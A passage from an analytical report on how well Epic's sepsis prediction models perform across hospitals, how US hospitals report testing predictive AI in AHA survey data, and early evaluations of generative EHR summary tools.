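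Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a gap of 0.19 between the best and worst sites, and version 2 narrowed that gap to 0.10. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 from its own tests, and this time only Michigan fell below that range. But version 1 at its best site still ranked patients slightly better than version 2 did at Michigan.

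The comparison favours version 2 in two ways. Epic had trained it on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to grade it. Its alerts were also live, and when a clinician responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, those orders meet part of that definition. Wong and colleagues checked for this second problem and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the switch. In the silent runs at Mass General Brigham and Tufts, clinicians saw no alerts, so the problem could not have arisen, and the AUROCs fell within the same range.

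The most important improvement is in timing. At Michigan, version 1 did no better than chance when researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians had begun to act. When Wong and colleagues made a similar exclusion, version 2's AUROC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the septic patients it flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, depending on the site. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC held up when the team counted only scores from before culture or antibiotic orders, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order.

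The headline figures are lower when the excluded patients are counted. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore left out patients who became septic during that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model flagged 60% of the remaining 70%, so it gave a usable warning for about 42% of Michigan's septic patients. The same calculation gives about 54% at Emory.

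Some of those patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. But the size of this gap depends on how fast a hospital draws blood and gets results, and it can measure that speed from its own laboratory records before it turns the model on.

The differences in AUROC also have local causes. Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at finding sepsis already present when patients arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more complicated. Michigan and Oregon, the two sites with only a specialist referral hospital, had the least emergency-department sepsis and the lowest AUROCs. Like version 1, version 2 did worse where more patients had sepsis.

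The mix of easy and hard cases probably matters too. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Giving these patients low scores is enough to raise a model's overall AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. A hospital that wants to use the model on its wards should therefore not rely on a figure that includes emergency patients who were never admitted.

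### The danger of copying another hospital's threshold

To catch 60% of the sepsis cases that the model can score, Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. A score of 20 would then raise an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The same score may mean different things at the two hospitals, because scores are not percentages of risk and each hospital's model learned from different patients.

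If Michigan raised its alert threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, it would get fewer alerts and miss more than the 40% of sepsis cases it already misses. The staff might well be pleased, because they would see fewer false alarms and have no easy way to see the missed patients. The mistake could go unnoticed for years unless somebody counted the septic patients who never triggered an alert. If Emory lowered its threshold to Michigan's 14, it would catch more cases but interrupt its nurses far more often, and they would probably notice the mistake within days.

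Epic's suggested threshold doesn't remove the need for local testing. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. At Tufts, this threshold caught 62% of cases. At Michigan, it would catch fewer than 60%, and at the other three health systems it would catch more. Epic lets each customer make the final choice of threshold.

At about 60% sensitivity, Michigan also flags more than twice as many patients as Emory. For every 1,000 encounters that the model can score, Michigan, using a threshold of 14, finds 25 of about 41 sepsis cases and flags about 190 patients in all. Emory finds 21 of about 35 cases and flags about 84 patients. Michigan might reasonably decide that 60% sensitivity is not worth so many alerts, but it needs its own figures to make that decision.

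One threshold may not suit all patients in a hospital network. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. At 18, the model still flagged 36% of the emergency admissions, and about one in five of those flagged had sepsis.

### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

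*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports results for 198,494 encounters under three definitions: Sepsis-3, SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event. The federal Medicare agency bases hospital quality reports on SEP-1, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the Adult Sepsis Event for surveillance. The PPV and warning time below are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

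| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |

The same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85, depending on whom the team counted as septic. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the highest PPV, partly because it counted less than half as many cases as Sepsis-3. A hospital that cares mainly about its Medicare quality reports and one that wants to find patients with confirmed organ failure could reasonably reach different decisions from these results.

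Two studies that both refer to Sepsis-3 may also have measured different things. Wong and colleagues looked for a rise in the full organ failure score, while Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter bedside version. Mass General Brigham dated sepsis onset from the first culture or antibiotics, whereas Wong and colleagues dated it from when the patient met the whole definition.

### One result per patient, or one per score

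A patient who stays in hospital for ten days gets about 960 scores. Most studies reduce these to one result per patient, usually the highest score before sepsis began or the patient went home. Tuttle and colleagues compared this patient-level method with a prediction-level one on 31,951 stays at Tufts. For the second method, at each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

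The AUROC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. At the threshold of 25, PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, so the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method makes the model look too good. For septic patients, it counted only the last eight hours before onset, so a false alarm three days earlier was ignored. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm because they typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost a week for those with sepsis. The prediction-level method avoids these problems, but its results depend on the choice of time window. The localised models did much better on other prediction-level tests, with AUROCs of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham over eight hours and 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems over twelve. Some of the difference may come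 from localisation and some from how each team calculated the results.

A hospital should choose between the methods based on how it uses the alerts. If a nurse puts each flagged patient on a watchlist once, the patient-level figure is close to what the nurse will experience. If the software interrupts a doctor whenever the score is high, the prediction-level figure is closer to what the doctor will experience. Wong and colleagues found a similar contrast at the four health systems. Staff there would have to assess 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, but 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours.

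Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the alert load, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Many patients who later developed sepsis had set off an early false alarm, so the later alert that could have helped them was muted. The simulation may overstate the harm, since a doctor who has seen one alert may watch the patient more closely. But muting is a local setting that can change how well the system works, so a hospital should test it along with the model.

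### Who is still on version 1

In May 2025, 125 healthcare organisations used version 1 and 78 used version 2, according to vendor figures in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. By August, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, on version 2 and more than 100 on version 1. About half of the customers were still using the old model nearly three years after the new one came out.

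The counts don't establish that these customers were inattentive. Michigan used version 1 for live alerts until it switched in about November 2024, even though its own researchers had published the best-known criticism of that version in 2021. Other customers may have tested version 1 and found that it worked well enough, as it might have at the site where its AUROC was 0.84. Some may have lacked the data or staff to localise version 2, or been partway through the switch.

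Moving to version 2 does not show that a customer tested it. A hospital could localise the model by training it on its own data, accept the suggested threshold and never measure the result. But a hospital that has gathered tens of thousands of past encounters and labelled the sepsis cases has already done much of the work of local validation. If customers do that work themselves, version 2 may lead to more testing than version 1 did. Neither count includes the number of customers that ran a test, which is the figure needed to answer the question.

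Published evidence again came late. Patel and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2025 and found one outside test of version 2, on emergency patients at MetroHealth. The four-system study followed in February 2026, more than three years after version 2's release. Customers who switched before then had little evidence besides Epic's figures and their own tests.

### Did the criticism cause the redesign?

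None of the sources establishes that the improved model removed the need for local testing. Epic said it began developing version 2 in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The Michigan study came out that June, so if Epic's date is right, the paper cannot have prompted the project. It could still have influenced the work, since Epic did not release the new model until the second half of 2022. Epic could also have known about some of the problems earlier, because one of its employees co-wrote the 2019 Colorado study that found late alerts.

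In 2021, the University of Michigan reported that Karandeep Singh had objected to the billing codes and to how Epic dated the onset of sepsis. Epic later changed both. Patient Safety Learning's *Epic’s overhaul of a flawed algorithm shows why AI oversight* (2022), a short summary of a STAT investigation, describes Epic as having been forced to rewrite the model but gives no evidence of what forced it.

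Epic said that it wanted to improve the software, and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The training data ended in 2015, so this is a fair defence of the original choice, but it doesn't explain as well why Epic took until 2022 to adopt a definition from 2016.

The product improved after outside testing, which may or may not have caused the improvement. The redesign also reduced the differences between hospitals but did not eliminate them. Epic told TechTarget in 2026 that it had designed localisation to address this variation.

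## Do customers of bundled AI test it less?

Most published tests of Epic's models come from academic medical centres, a small and unusual group of customers. The only large source of data on testing at other hospitals is a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade group. In that survey, hospitals that use Epic report more testing of predictive AI than hospitals with other records systems, even though they rely more on their vendor's models. This counts against the idea that bundling by itself makes customers test less. But independent hospitals report the least testing, and few of them have built their own models, so bundling may still reduce testing at hospitals like these.

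### Who answers, and what the AHA asks

The AHA sends its information technology survey to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's software, usually the chief information officer, fill it in. In 2023, the first year with questions on predictive AI, 2,547 non-federal acute care hospitals replied, a response rate of 58%. The rate was 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

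Hospitals that don't reply to the survey tend to be smaller and more rural, and are less likely to belong to a multi-hospital system, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025). Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to similar hospitals that did reply, but they can correct only for traits they can observe. Hospitals that lack the staff to fill in a survey may well lack the staff to test a model, in which case the national figures for testing are somewhat too high.

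*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal office that funds the survey, reprints the survey's wording. The AHA asks what share of a hospital's predictive models someone has "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", with the options all, most, some, few, none and don't know. Respondents answer separately about accuracy and bias, such as different false-positive rates across racial groups. Since 2024 they have also answered about evaluation or monitoring after a model goes into use.

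The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has a separate question about whether the hospital has information on each tool's development and testing, so a hospital that has only read the vendor's documents should not report that as an evaluation.

The wording is otherwise loose. An analysis that the vendor ran on the hospital's data would count. An afternoon of spreadsheet analysis would count the same as MetroHealth's nine-month silent run of the sepsis model. For the third item, a single check after launch is enough.

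Because of the words "or health system", a hospital can truthfully report an evaluation done only at another hospital in its network. In the nine-hospital network where the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied so widely, all nine could have reported an evaluation after a test at one hospital where the model was more accurate.

Each answer also covers a whole hospital rather than a single model. A hospital that tests its only model answers "all", while one that tests nine of its twenty models probably answers "some", although it has done far more testing.

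### The first national figures

In January 2025, Paige Nong and four colleagues published the first national analysis of these answers in *Health Affairs*, using the 2023 survey. They found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their EHR vendor (Healthcare Innovation, *Researchers*, 2025). Among hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

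Hospitals that built some of their own models tested more, as did those with high operating margins and those in multi-hospital systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers thought the hospitals that built models probably tested more because building and testing a model take similar expertise. This is plausible because a team that has built a model has already extracted past cases, labelled the outcomes and checked the model's predictions against them, so testing the vendor's model is a fairly small extra job.

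This result weakly supports one part of the hypothesis, that customers test bundled AI less than AI they build themselves. In 2023, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI had vendor models and 54% had built their own, so at least 33% had both. This means at least six in ten of the hospitals that built models were also running bundled ones. When such a hospital reports that it has tested most of its models, the untested ones could be the vendor's or its own.

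The result also doesn't establish that customers test bundled AI less than AI they buy separately. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes the comparison group as hospitals using models from "external developers", which would include separately purchased products as well as bundled ones. If hospitals test both kinds equally little, the cause is that they get AI from outside, and bundling has no additional effect.

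Testing also varied with the AI's purpose. Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to report evaluating them locally than hospitals that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing. Nong and colleagues suggested that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative tools as low-risk.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes how clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a scheduling tool in their EHR. The tool predicted which patients would miss an appointment, so that the clinic could double-book the slot. Its inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, so these traits partly determined who was likely to be double-booked. If both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. The health system decided to offer flexible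 appointment times, telehealth and help with transport instead. A test of accuracy alone would not have exposed this problem, because a tool that predicted missed appointments very well could still have shortened poorer patients' visits.

### Why 61% and 82% are not a trend

Chang and colleagues report that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy in 2024, 21 percentage points more than the 61% Nong and colleagues found for 2023. But the 82% includes every hospital that tested any of its models, while the 61% almost certainly includes only hospitals that tested all or most of them.

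Federal figures for 2023 make it fairly clear that the earlier study's 61% and 44% are the shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy and for bias. Chang and colleagues found nearly the same shares that year, 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also describes the earlier result as the share of hospitals that tested "consistently", and two of its three authors worked on the earlier study.

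| Share of hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or few models for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or few models for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Evaluated or monitored some or few models after launch | not asked | 20% |

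The share of hospitals that tested any model for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%, and the share that tested any for bias rose from 73% to 74%. The share that tested all or most of their models rose more, and the share that tested only some or few fell by nearly as much. Most likely, hospitals that already tested some of their models began testing most of them, while few hospitals that tested none began testing any.

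The distinction also makes the 2023 result look less bad. In the federal figures, only about 20% of hospitals reported no test or did not know of one. Healthcare Innovation wrote that more than a third of hospitals provided no assurance of accuracy, but the federal figures show that about half of that group had tested some of their models.

The "don't know" answers add uncertainty. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, 21% did not know about testing for bias, and 18% did not know about evaluation after launch. Chang and colleagues appear to keep these hospitals in the total, which in effect counts them as not testing. Since 82% reported testing at least a few models for accuracy and 15% did not know, only about 3% said they had tested none.

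Even if every respondent answered honestly, the true share of hospitals that test nothing for accuracy could therefore be between 3% and 18%, and the share that test all or most of their models between 71% and 86%.

Some of these respondents had probably just not heard about a test. Most hospitals (74%) named more than one body as accountable for evaluating AI. Two-thirds named a dedicated committee and 60% named department heads, while only 41% named IT staff. A radiology department could test a model without telling the chief information officer. But if the person who knows the hospital's software best never heard about a test, it probably did little to change how the hospital uses the model. So counting "don't know" as untested seems reasonable for most purposes.

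The results also depend on which hospitals are counted. Everson and colleagues used the same 2024 survey and found that 66% of hospitals using predictive AI tested most or all models for accuracy and 53% for bias, about five points below the federal figures. They counted 1,752 such hospitals, including some whose models run outside the EHR, whereas Chang and colleagues counted 1,587. Anyone comparing a future survey with these results will need to know which group it covers, because a five-point gap is more than half the reported rise in accuracy testing.

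Everson and colleagues also counted how many of the three practices each hospital followed for most or all of its models. About 47% followed all three, 33% followed none, and the remaining fifth followed one or two. Hospitals seem either to have a routine for testing AI or to lack one, so a model's source may matter less than which hospital runs it. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because respondents who rushed and ticked the same column in all three rows would produce the same pattern.

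### Epic's customers report more testing

Chang and colleagues break down the 2024 answers by type of hospital. They refer only to the "market leading vendor", which Richwine and colleagues identify as Epic. The testing columns below seem to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models, since the columns average out to the national 71%, 57% and 58%.

| Hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Use the EHR vendor's models | Built some models | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Evaluated or monitored after launch |
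|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic customers | 90% | 56% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 59% | 38% | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| Members of a hospital system | 79% | 55% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 82% | 23% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 90% | 44% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 77% | 52% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| For-profit | 25% | 43% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Non-profit | 89% | 54% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
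| Government-owned | 86% | 35% | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Epic's customers report testing AI more than other hospitals do, by 28 percentage points for accuracy, 19 for bias and 14 for evaluation after launch. Far more of them use their vendor's models, so they should test less if bundling discouraged testing. In 2023, 69% of Epic's customers and 53% of other hospitals reported testing for accuracy, a gap of 16 points. Accuracy testing then stayed flat among customers of other vendors, so the national rise came from Epic's customers.

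The AHA's question probably makes this gap look smaller than it is. Richwine and colleagues found that Epic's customers reported about two more uses of AI in the 2025 survey than similar hospitals with other vendors did. A hospital with more models has to test more of them before it can say it has tested most.

The comparison hospitals are also a select group. In 2024, 90% of Epic's customers used predictive AI, but only 50% of other vendors' customers did. Those that used it were presumably better equipped than those that didn't, yet they still tested it less than Epic's customers did.

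The gap matters less for patients than these percentages suggest, because a much larger share of Epic's customers use predictive AI. Of every 100 Epic hospitals, about 90 use it, and about 18 of those don't report testing most of it. Of every 100 hospitals with other vendors, about 50 use it, and about 24 of those don't report testing most of it. So the chance that a hospital runs mostly untested predictive AI is fairly similar in the two groups.

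Epic may be part of the reason, since it supplies tools for local validation and encourages hospitals to localise its newer sepsis model. A chief information officer might count localising the model as an evaluation even if nobody then measured its accuracy, so some of the 80% may not reflect testing at all.

### The hospitals that test least

At the other extreme, 41% of independent hospitals with predictive AI reported testing all or most of it for accuracy in 2024, compared with 76% of hospitals in a system. This is the widest gap in the federal breakdown. Critical access hospitals, which the brief defines as small rural hospitals with fewer than 25 beds, also tested less than others, at 59% compared with 74%.

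Critical access hospitals and independent hospitals depend on their EHR vendors in different ways. Critical access hospitals were more likely than other hospitals to use vendor models (90% against 77%). Independent hospitals used them about as often as system members (82% against 79%) and differed mainly in having fewer alternatives. Only 23% of independent hospitals had built a model, compared with 55% of system members, and 40% had one from a third party, compared with 54%.

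Bundled AI seems most likely to go untested at hospitals that lack the staff to build or test any model, and this is the version of the hypothesis that the survey supports. Such a hospital can run a vendor's model because the model comes with the records system, is already connected to the data, and can be turned on without a data scientist. But the hospital would need someone with data science skills to find out whether the model works there.

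The survey does not establish that bundling causes the lack of testing, even in this group. An independent hospital that bought a separate product might test it just as little. Bundling may instead bring models to hospitals that could not otherwise run them, which would increase the amount of untested AI in use without making any hospital less careful. Still, only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of system members.

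The AHA began asking about testing too recently to show much of a trend, but the hospital groups with the lowest rates of accuracy testing did not improve between 2023 and 2024. The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals and from 55% to 53% among government-owned ones, and stayed at 59% among critical access hospitals. Among system members, it rose from 66% to 76%.

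The 2024 figure for independents covers only about 170 hospitals, so the three-point fall could easily be chance. The gap between independents and system members is far too large to be chance. In an interview with the Association of Health Care Journalists about the 2023 results, Nong said her team wanted to know whether the divide between well-resourced and under-resourced hospitals was growing. For accuracy testing, the gap between system members and independents grew from 22 points to 35 in one year.

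### Can other differences explain the gaps?

For-profit hospitals complicate this account because they fit the pattern that the broad hypothesis predicts. Only 25% of those with predictive AI used models from their EHR vendor, while 79% had some from third parties, and they reported more testing than any other group in the breakdown.

However, the for-profit figures may reflect the answers of only a few companies. The 2024 data cover 222 for-profit hospitals. Many for-profit hospitals belong to large chains, where one head office may choose the AI and answer the survey for dozens of sites. This could explain why the for-profit figures for accuracy and bias are both 83%, while the non-profit figures differ by 17 points.

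Other results in the brief change sharply, which suggests that a few large organisations may be driving them. Among hospitals with no models from their EHR vendor, the share using AI to identify high-risk outpatients rose by 51 percentage points in one year, and the share using it for billing rose by 60. Chang and colleagues attribute such changes partly to decisions made by whole hospital systems. The for-profit result is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it would be if the 222 hospitals had each decided independently.

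Differences unrelated to the vendor could also explain the gap between Epic's customers and other hospitals. System membership is the obvious candidate because members and independents differ so much in how often they test, but a rough calculation suggests that it cannot explain the whole gap. Suppose that membership alone decided testing, so that 76% of members and 41% of independents tested most of their models, whatever their vendor. About 16% of the hospitals with predictive AI are independent, and about a third use a vendor other than Epic. Even if every independent hospital were in that third, independents would make up only about half of it. About 59% of the hospitals in that third would then test most of their models, compared with 76% of Epic's customers. That is a gap of 17 points, while the actual gap is 28.

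Hospital size probably explains little of the remaining gap in testing. In 2024, 65% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds tested all or most models for accuracy, compared with 75% of medium-sized hospitals and 74% of those with 400 beds or more. Finances may explain more, since Nong and colleagues found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins. Several such differences together could account for the rest of the gap.

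In the unadjusted 2024 figures, 56% of Epic's customers had built their own predictive models, compared with 38% of other hospitals. After Richwine and colleagues adjusted the 2025 survey answers for system membership, size, finances and other traits, Epic's customers were no more likely than others to build them. System members were 43 percentage points more likely to build predictive models than similar independent hospitals, and hospitals with the highest margins were 15 points more likely than those with lower ones. If hospitals with the skills to build models also tend to have the skills to test them, the difference in testing between Epic's customers and others may also shrink after adjustment.

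To support the broad hypothesis, the pattern would have to reverse, with Epic's customers testing less than hospitals of the same size, wealth and membership that use other vendors. There is no evidence in the published figures that they do. A hospital's resources appear to explain much of the variation in testing, and having a vendor with many bundled models does not visibly reduce testing.

### What the survey leaves unanswered

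The AHA survey does not ask about testing separately for each source of AI. Suppose a hospital uses its EHR vendor's sepsis score, a separately bought tool for reading X-rays, and a readmission model built by its own analysts. If it has tested the last two but not the sepsis score, it will report that it has tested most of its models. A hospital that has tested all but the X-ray tool would give the same answer. The hypothesis predicts that the first case is more common, but the survey cannot distinguish the two.

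Fierce Healthcare reports that in 2023, 24% of hospitals with predictive AI used only their EHR vendor's models, so their answers about testing refer only to bundled AI. Comparing them with similar hospitals that bought only from third parties would be the most direct way to use these data to check whether customers test bundled AI less, but the federal brief does not include that comparison.

According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, so a comparison by source using the 2024 data would have to leave out about one hospital in six. The increase probably reflects a change in the form or in who filled it in, since so many hospitals are unlikely to have lost track of who developed their models in one year.

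All the answers are self-reported, and nobody checks them against records of actual tests. Respondents may remember wrongly, or give the answer that makes their hospital look responsible. The United States has about 4,400 non-federal general acute care hospitals. If 71% use predictive AI and 71% of those test all or most of it, roughly 2,200 hospitals do that much testing. Yet Patel and colleagues found only 22 published external studies of Epic's models.

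Most hospitals have no reason to publish a routine check, so some of this difference is expected. But published tests like Michigan's took a research team, and 2,200 hospitals are unlikely to do comparable work on most of their models. Many of the reported evaluations are probably much less thorough, and the survey didn't measure their quality.

The evidence on change over time covers only two years, and the samples differ. The federal analysis drew on 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and 2,080 in 2024, so part of the rise in testing could come from changes in which hospitals replied. Still, reported testing rose, whereas erosion would have meant a fall. Reliance on vendors for predictive models did not grow much, with 79% of users having models from their EHR vendor in 2023 and 80% in 2024. The 2025 figure was 74%, but it also covers models outside the EHR, so it isn't strictly comparable.

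Following the same hospitals from year to year would be more informative. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* uses 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals over two years, so about 1,500 hospitals responded in both years. Researchers could check whether hospitals that added vendor models in 2024 then tested a smaller share of their AI than hospitals that did not.

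The newest published figures on testing appear to come from the 2024 survey. The AHA repeated the questions in 2025, but Richwine and colleagues' analysis of the answers, published in October 2026, covers adoption and sources and gives no results for testing. By then, many hospitals had also adopted generative AI, and the AHA asks about its testing separately.

The American Hospital Association (2026) questionnaire includes the same testing questions, still without a breakdown by source. A new item covers whether the hospital routinely uses an early-detection algorithm for sepsis. The answers should give the first national count of hospitals that use one, but the form has no question about whether they have tested it.

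## Is the generative AI inside records systems tested?

Generative AI writes text, such as a reply to a patient or a summary of a hospital stay. A few academic hospitals have tested the generative tools in their records systems, mostly on a small scale. Many of these tests measured time saved or staff opinion more closely than accuracy. There is little evidence about other hospitals. The AHA's 2024 survey asked about testing only for predictive AI, and no national testing rate for generative AI seems to have appeared since.

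### How it spread and who supplies it

Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI integrated with the EHR in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. If all of them had followed through, the share would have reached about 56% in 2025. The comparable 2025 figure is 61%, which is nearly double the 2024 share but only a little above what hospitals had planned. Richwine and colleagues described the growth as far beyond earlier projections, but their 2025 figure of 77% covers any generative AI, including tools outside the EHR that the 2024 figure left out.

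The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was the ambient scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinician's note. This market developed largely outside the EHR vendors. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, estimated that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic had adopted a third-party scribe by June 2025 or belonged to a health system that was adopting one. Three products made up more than 80% of the installations.

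Bundling is strongest for text that starts and ends in the patient's record. Among hospitals using AI for each task, 77% got their drafted patient messages solely from the EHR vendor (roughly a third of all US hospitals), and 67% got their discharge summaries that way (roughly a quarter). Across all uses, though, 85% of hospitals with generative AI had some from a third party and 61% had some from their EHR vendor, so the platforms have not captured the market. Their share may grow. Epic released its own scribe, AI Charting, in February 2026, after the survey closed, and DHInsights' *Epic shakes up the AI ambient listening market with integrated option* (2026) suggests it could displace the popular third-party products.

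Generative AI is also reaching hospitals with little experience of testing. Critical access hospitals tested their predictive models less than other hospitals did. In 2025 they were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues found no clear difference in their use of generative AI. And 12% of all hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, so their staff may never have evaluated a model.

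### Did the hospitals that test more wait longer?

Everson and colleagues counted how many of the three testing practices (for accuracy, for bias and after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. They compared that count with the hospital's plans for generative AI in 2024.

| Practices applied to predictive AI | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
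|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

According to the paper's abstract, hospitals with robust evaluation were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than already using it, but the raw shares are equal, at 40.2%. Better evidence of caution comes from comparing hospitals that were using or planning to use generative AI. After adjustment for size, ownership, vendor and other traits, those with all three testing practices were 12 percentage points less likely to have started than those with one. Everson and colleagues suggest that the most thorough testers wanted more evidence first. Hospitals with no testing practices were also slower to start than those with one, so less testing did not consistently go with earlier adoption.

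For-profit chains could account for part of this pattern. Only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals were using generative AI in 2024, while 51% planned to use it. They also reported the most testing of predictive AI. The adjustment includes ownership, but a few head offices may have made the decisions for many of these hospitals.

Whether hospitals adopted generative AI seems to have depended more on whether their vendor offered it than on whether they could test it. Among hospitals using or planning to use generative AI, those with predictive AI from their EHR vendor were 22 percentage points more likely to have started using generative AI than those that got all their predictive models elsewhere. 24% of Epic's customers had no plans to use generative AI in the coming year, compared with 62% of Oracle's.

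### Why text is harder to test than a risk score

A hospital can check a sepsis score against what happened to the patient, but a summary of a patient's record has no such outcome to check against, and two good doctors would write it differently. An emergency physician may want the allergies and the last heart scan, while a family doctor may want to know which medicines changed and why. They may also disagree about whether a list of old illnesses is thorough or cluttered.

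Omissions are the hardest errors to find in a summary of a patient's record. A doctor who knows the patient may notice an invented diagnosis because it appears in the summary. But to notice a missing diagnosis, the doctor has to have read the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

A hospital that measures only the quality of the drafts also doesn't learn whether clinicians catch and fix errors before replies are sent. In an early study of GPT-4 replies described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, 58% of drafts were acceptable without changes and 7% were unsafe if left unedited. How many unsafe replies would reach patients depends on how carefully busy staff read the drafts, which can vary by clinic and time of day.

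### Asking clinicians to review the output

UC San Diego Health ran one of the more informative public tests of a bundled summary tool. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten physicians tried Epic's note-summary tool on recent patient records in August and September 2024, before the hospital put it into use. Karandeep Singh, who had co-written the Michigan study of the sepsis model, was a co-author.

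Epic required a structured rating for each summary, and physicians rated 133 of the 208 positively. They also wrote comments on 147, which two reviewers sorted by type. Forty-six comments were about missing information, 20 about confusing information, and only five about invented or wrong facts. In one case, the tool left out that a patient was being evaluated for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note it had summarised. Physicians may not have noticed every omission, so the true number is probably higher. They also criticised some positively rated summaries in their comments, which a hospital would miss if it collected only the ratings.

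One of the five factual errors concerned the severity of a patient's narrowed heart valve. According to the paper's main text, the tool wrote "severe" instead of "moderate", but according to the physician's comment it did the reverse, which suggests that human reviewers can make the same kind of mistake.

UC San Diego could do little about the causes of the problems it found. Epic's tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, with one fixed prompt for every customer and a limit of 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) for the notes and summary combined. One physician complained that this left room for only two notes. Current models accept far longer inputs, so the results are a poor guide to how often today's tools make mistakes. Kahl and colleagues argue that other hospitals should expect similar results because the prompt is the same everywhere. Their argument is convincing for the length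 limit but less so for omissions, which also depend on how local staff write their notes.

NYU Langone Health tried Epic's summaries with 22 clinicians from November 2024, measuring how long they spent reviewing charts and asking how accurate and useful they found the summaries. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* acknowledges that the clinicians had volunteered and were probably more receptive to new technology than most. They also could not see which version of the model they were using, though Epic's documentation suggested it was GPT-4-turbo.

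Later second-hand reports also describe incomplete summaries. The consultancy Galen Growth cites a Mayo Clinic study of five platforms that found an average error rate of about 26%, with omissions making up roughly three-quarters of the errors. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint on an EHR-integrated tool that doctors found easy to use but that did not use most of the patient's record. According to Galen Growth, Epic reported that its own summaries were being used more than 16 million times a month by February 2026.

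### Sorting and counting the errors

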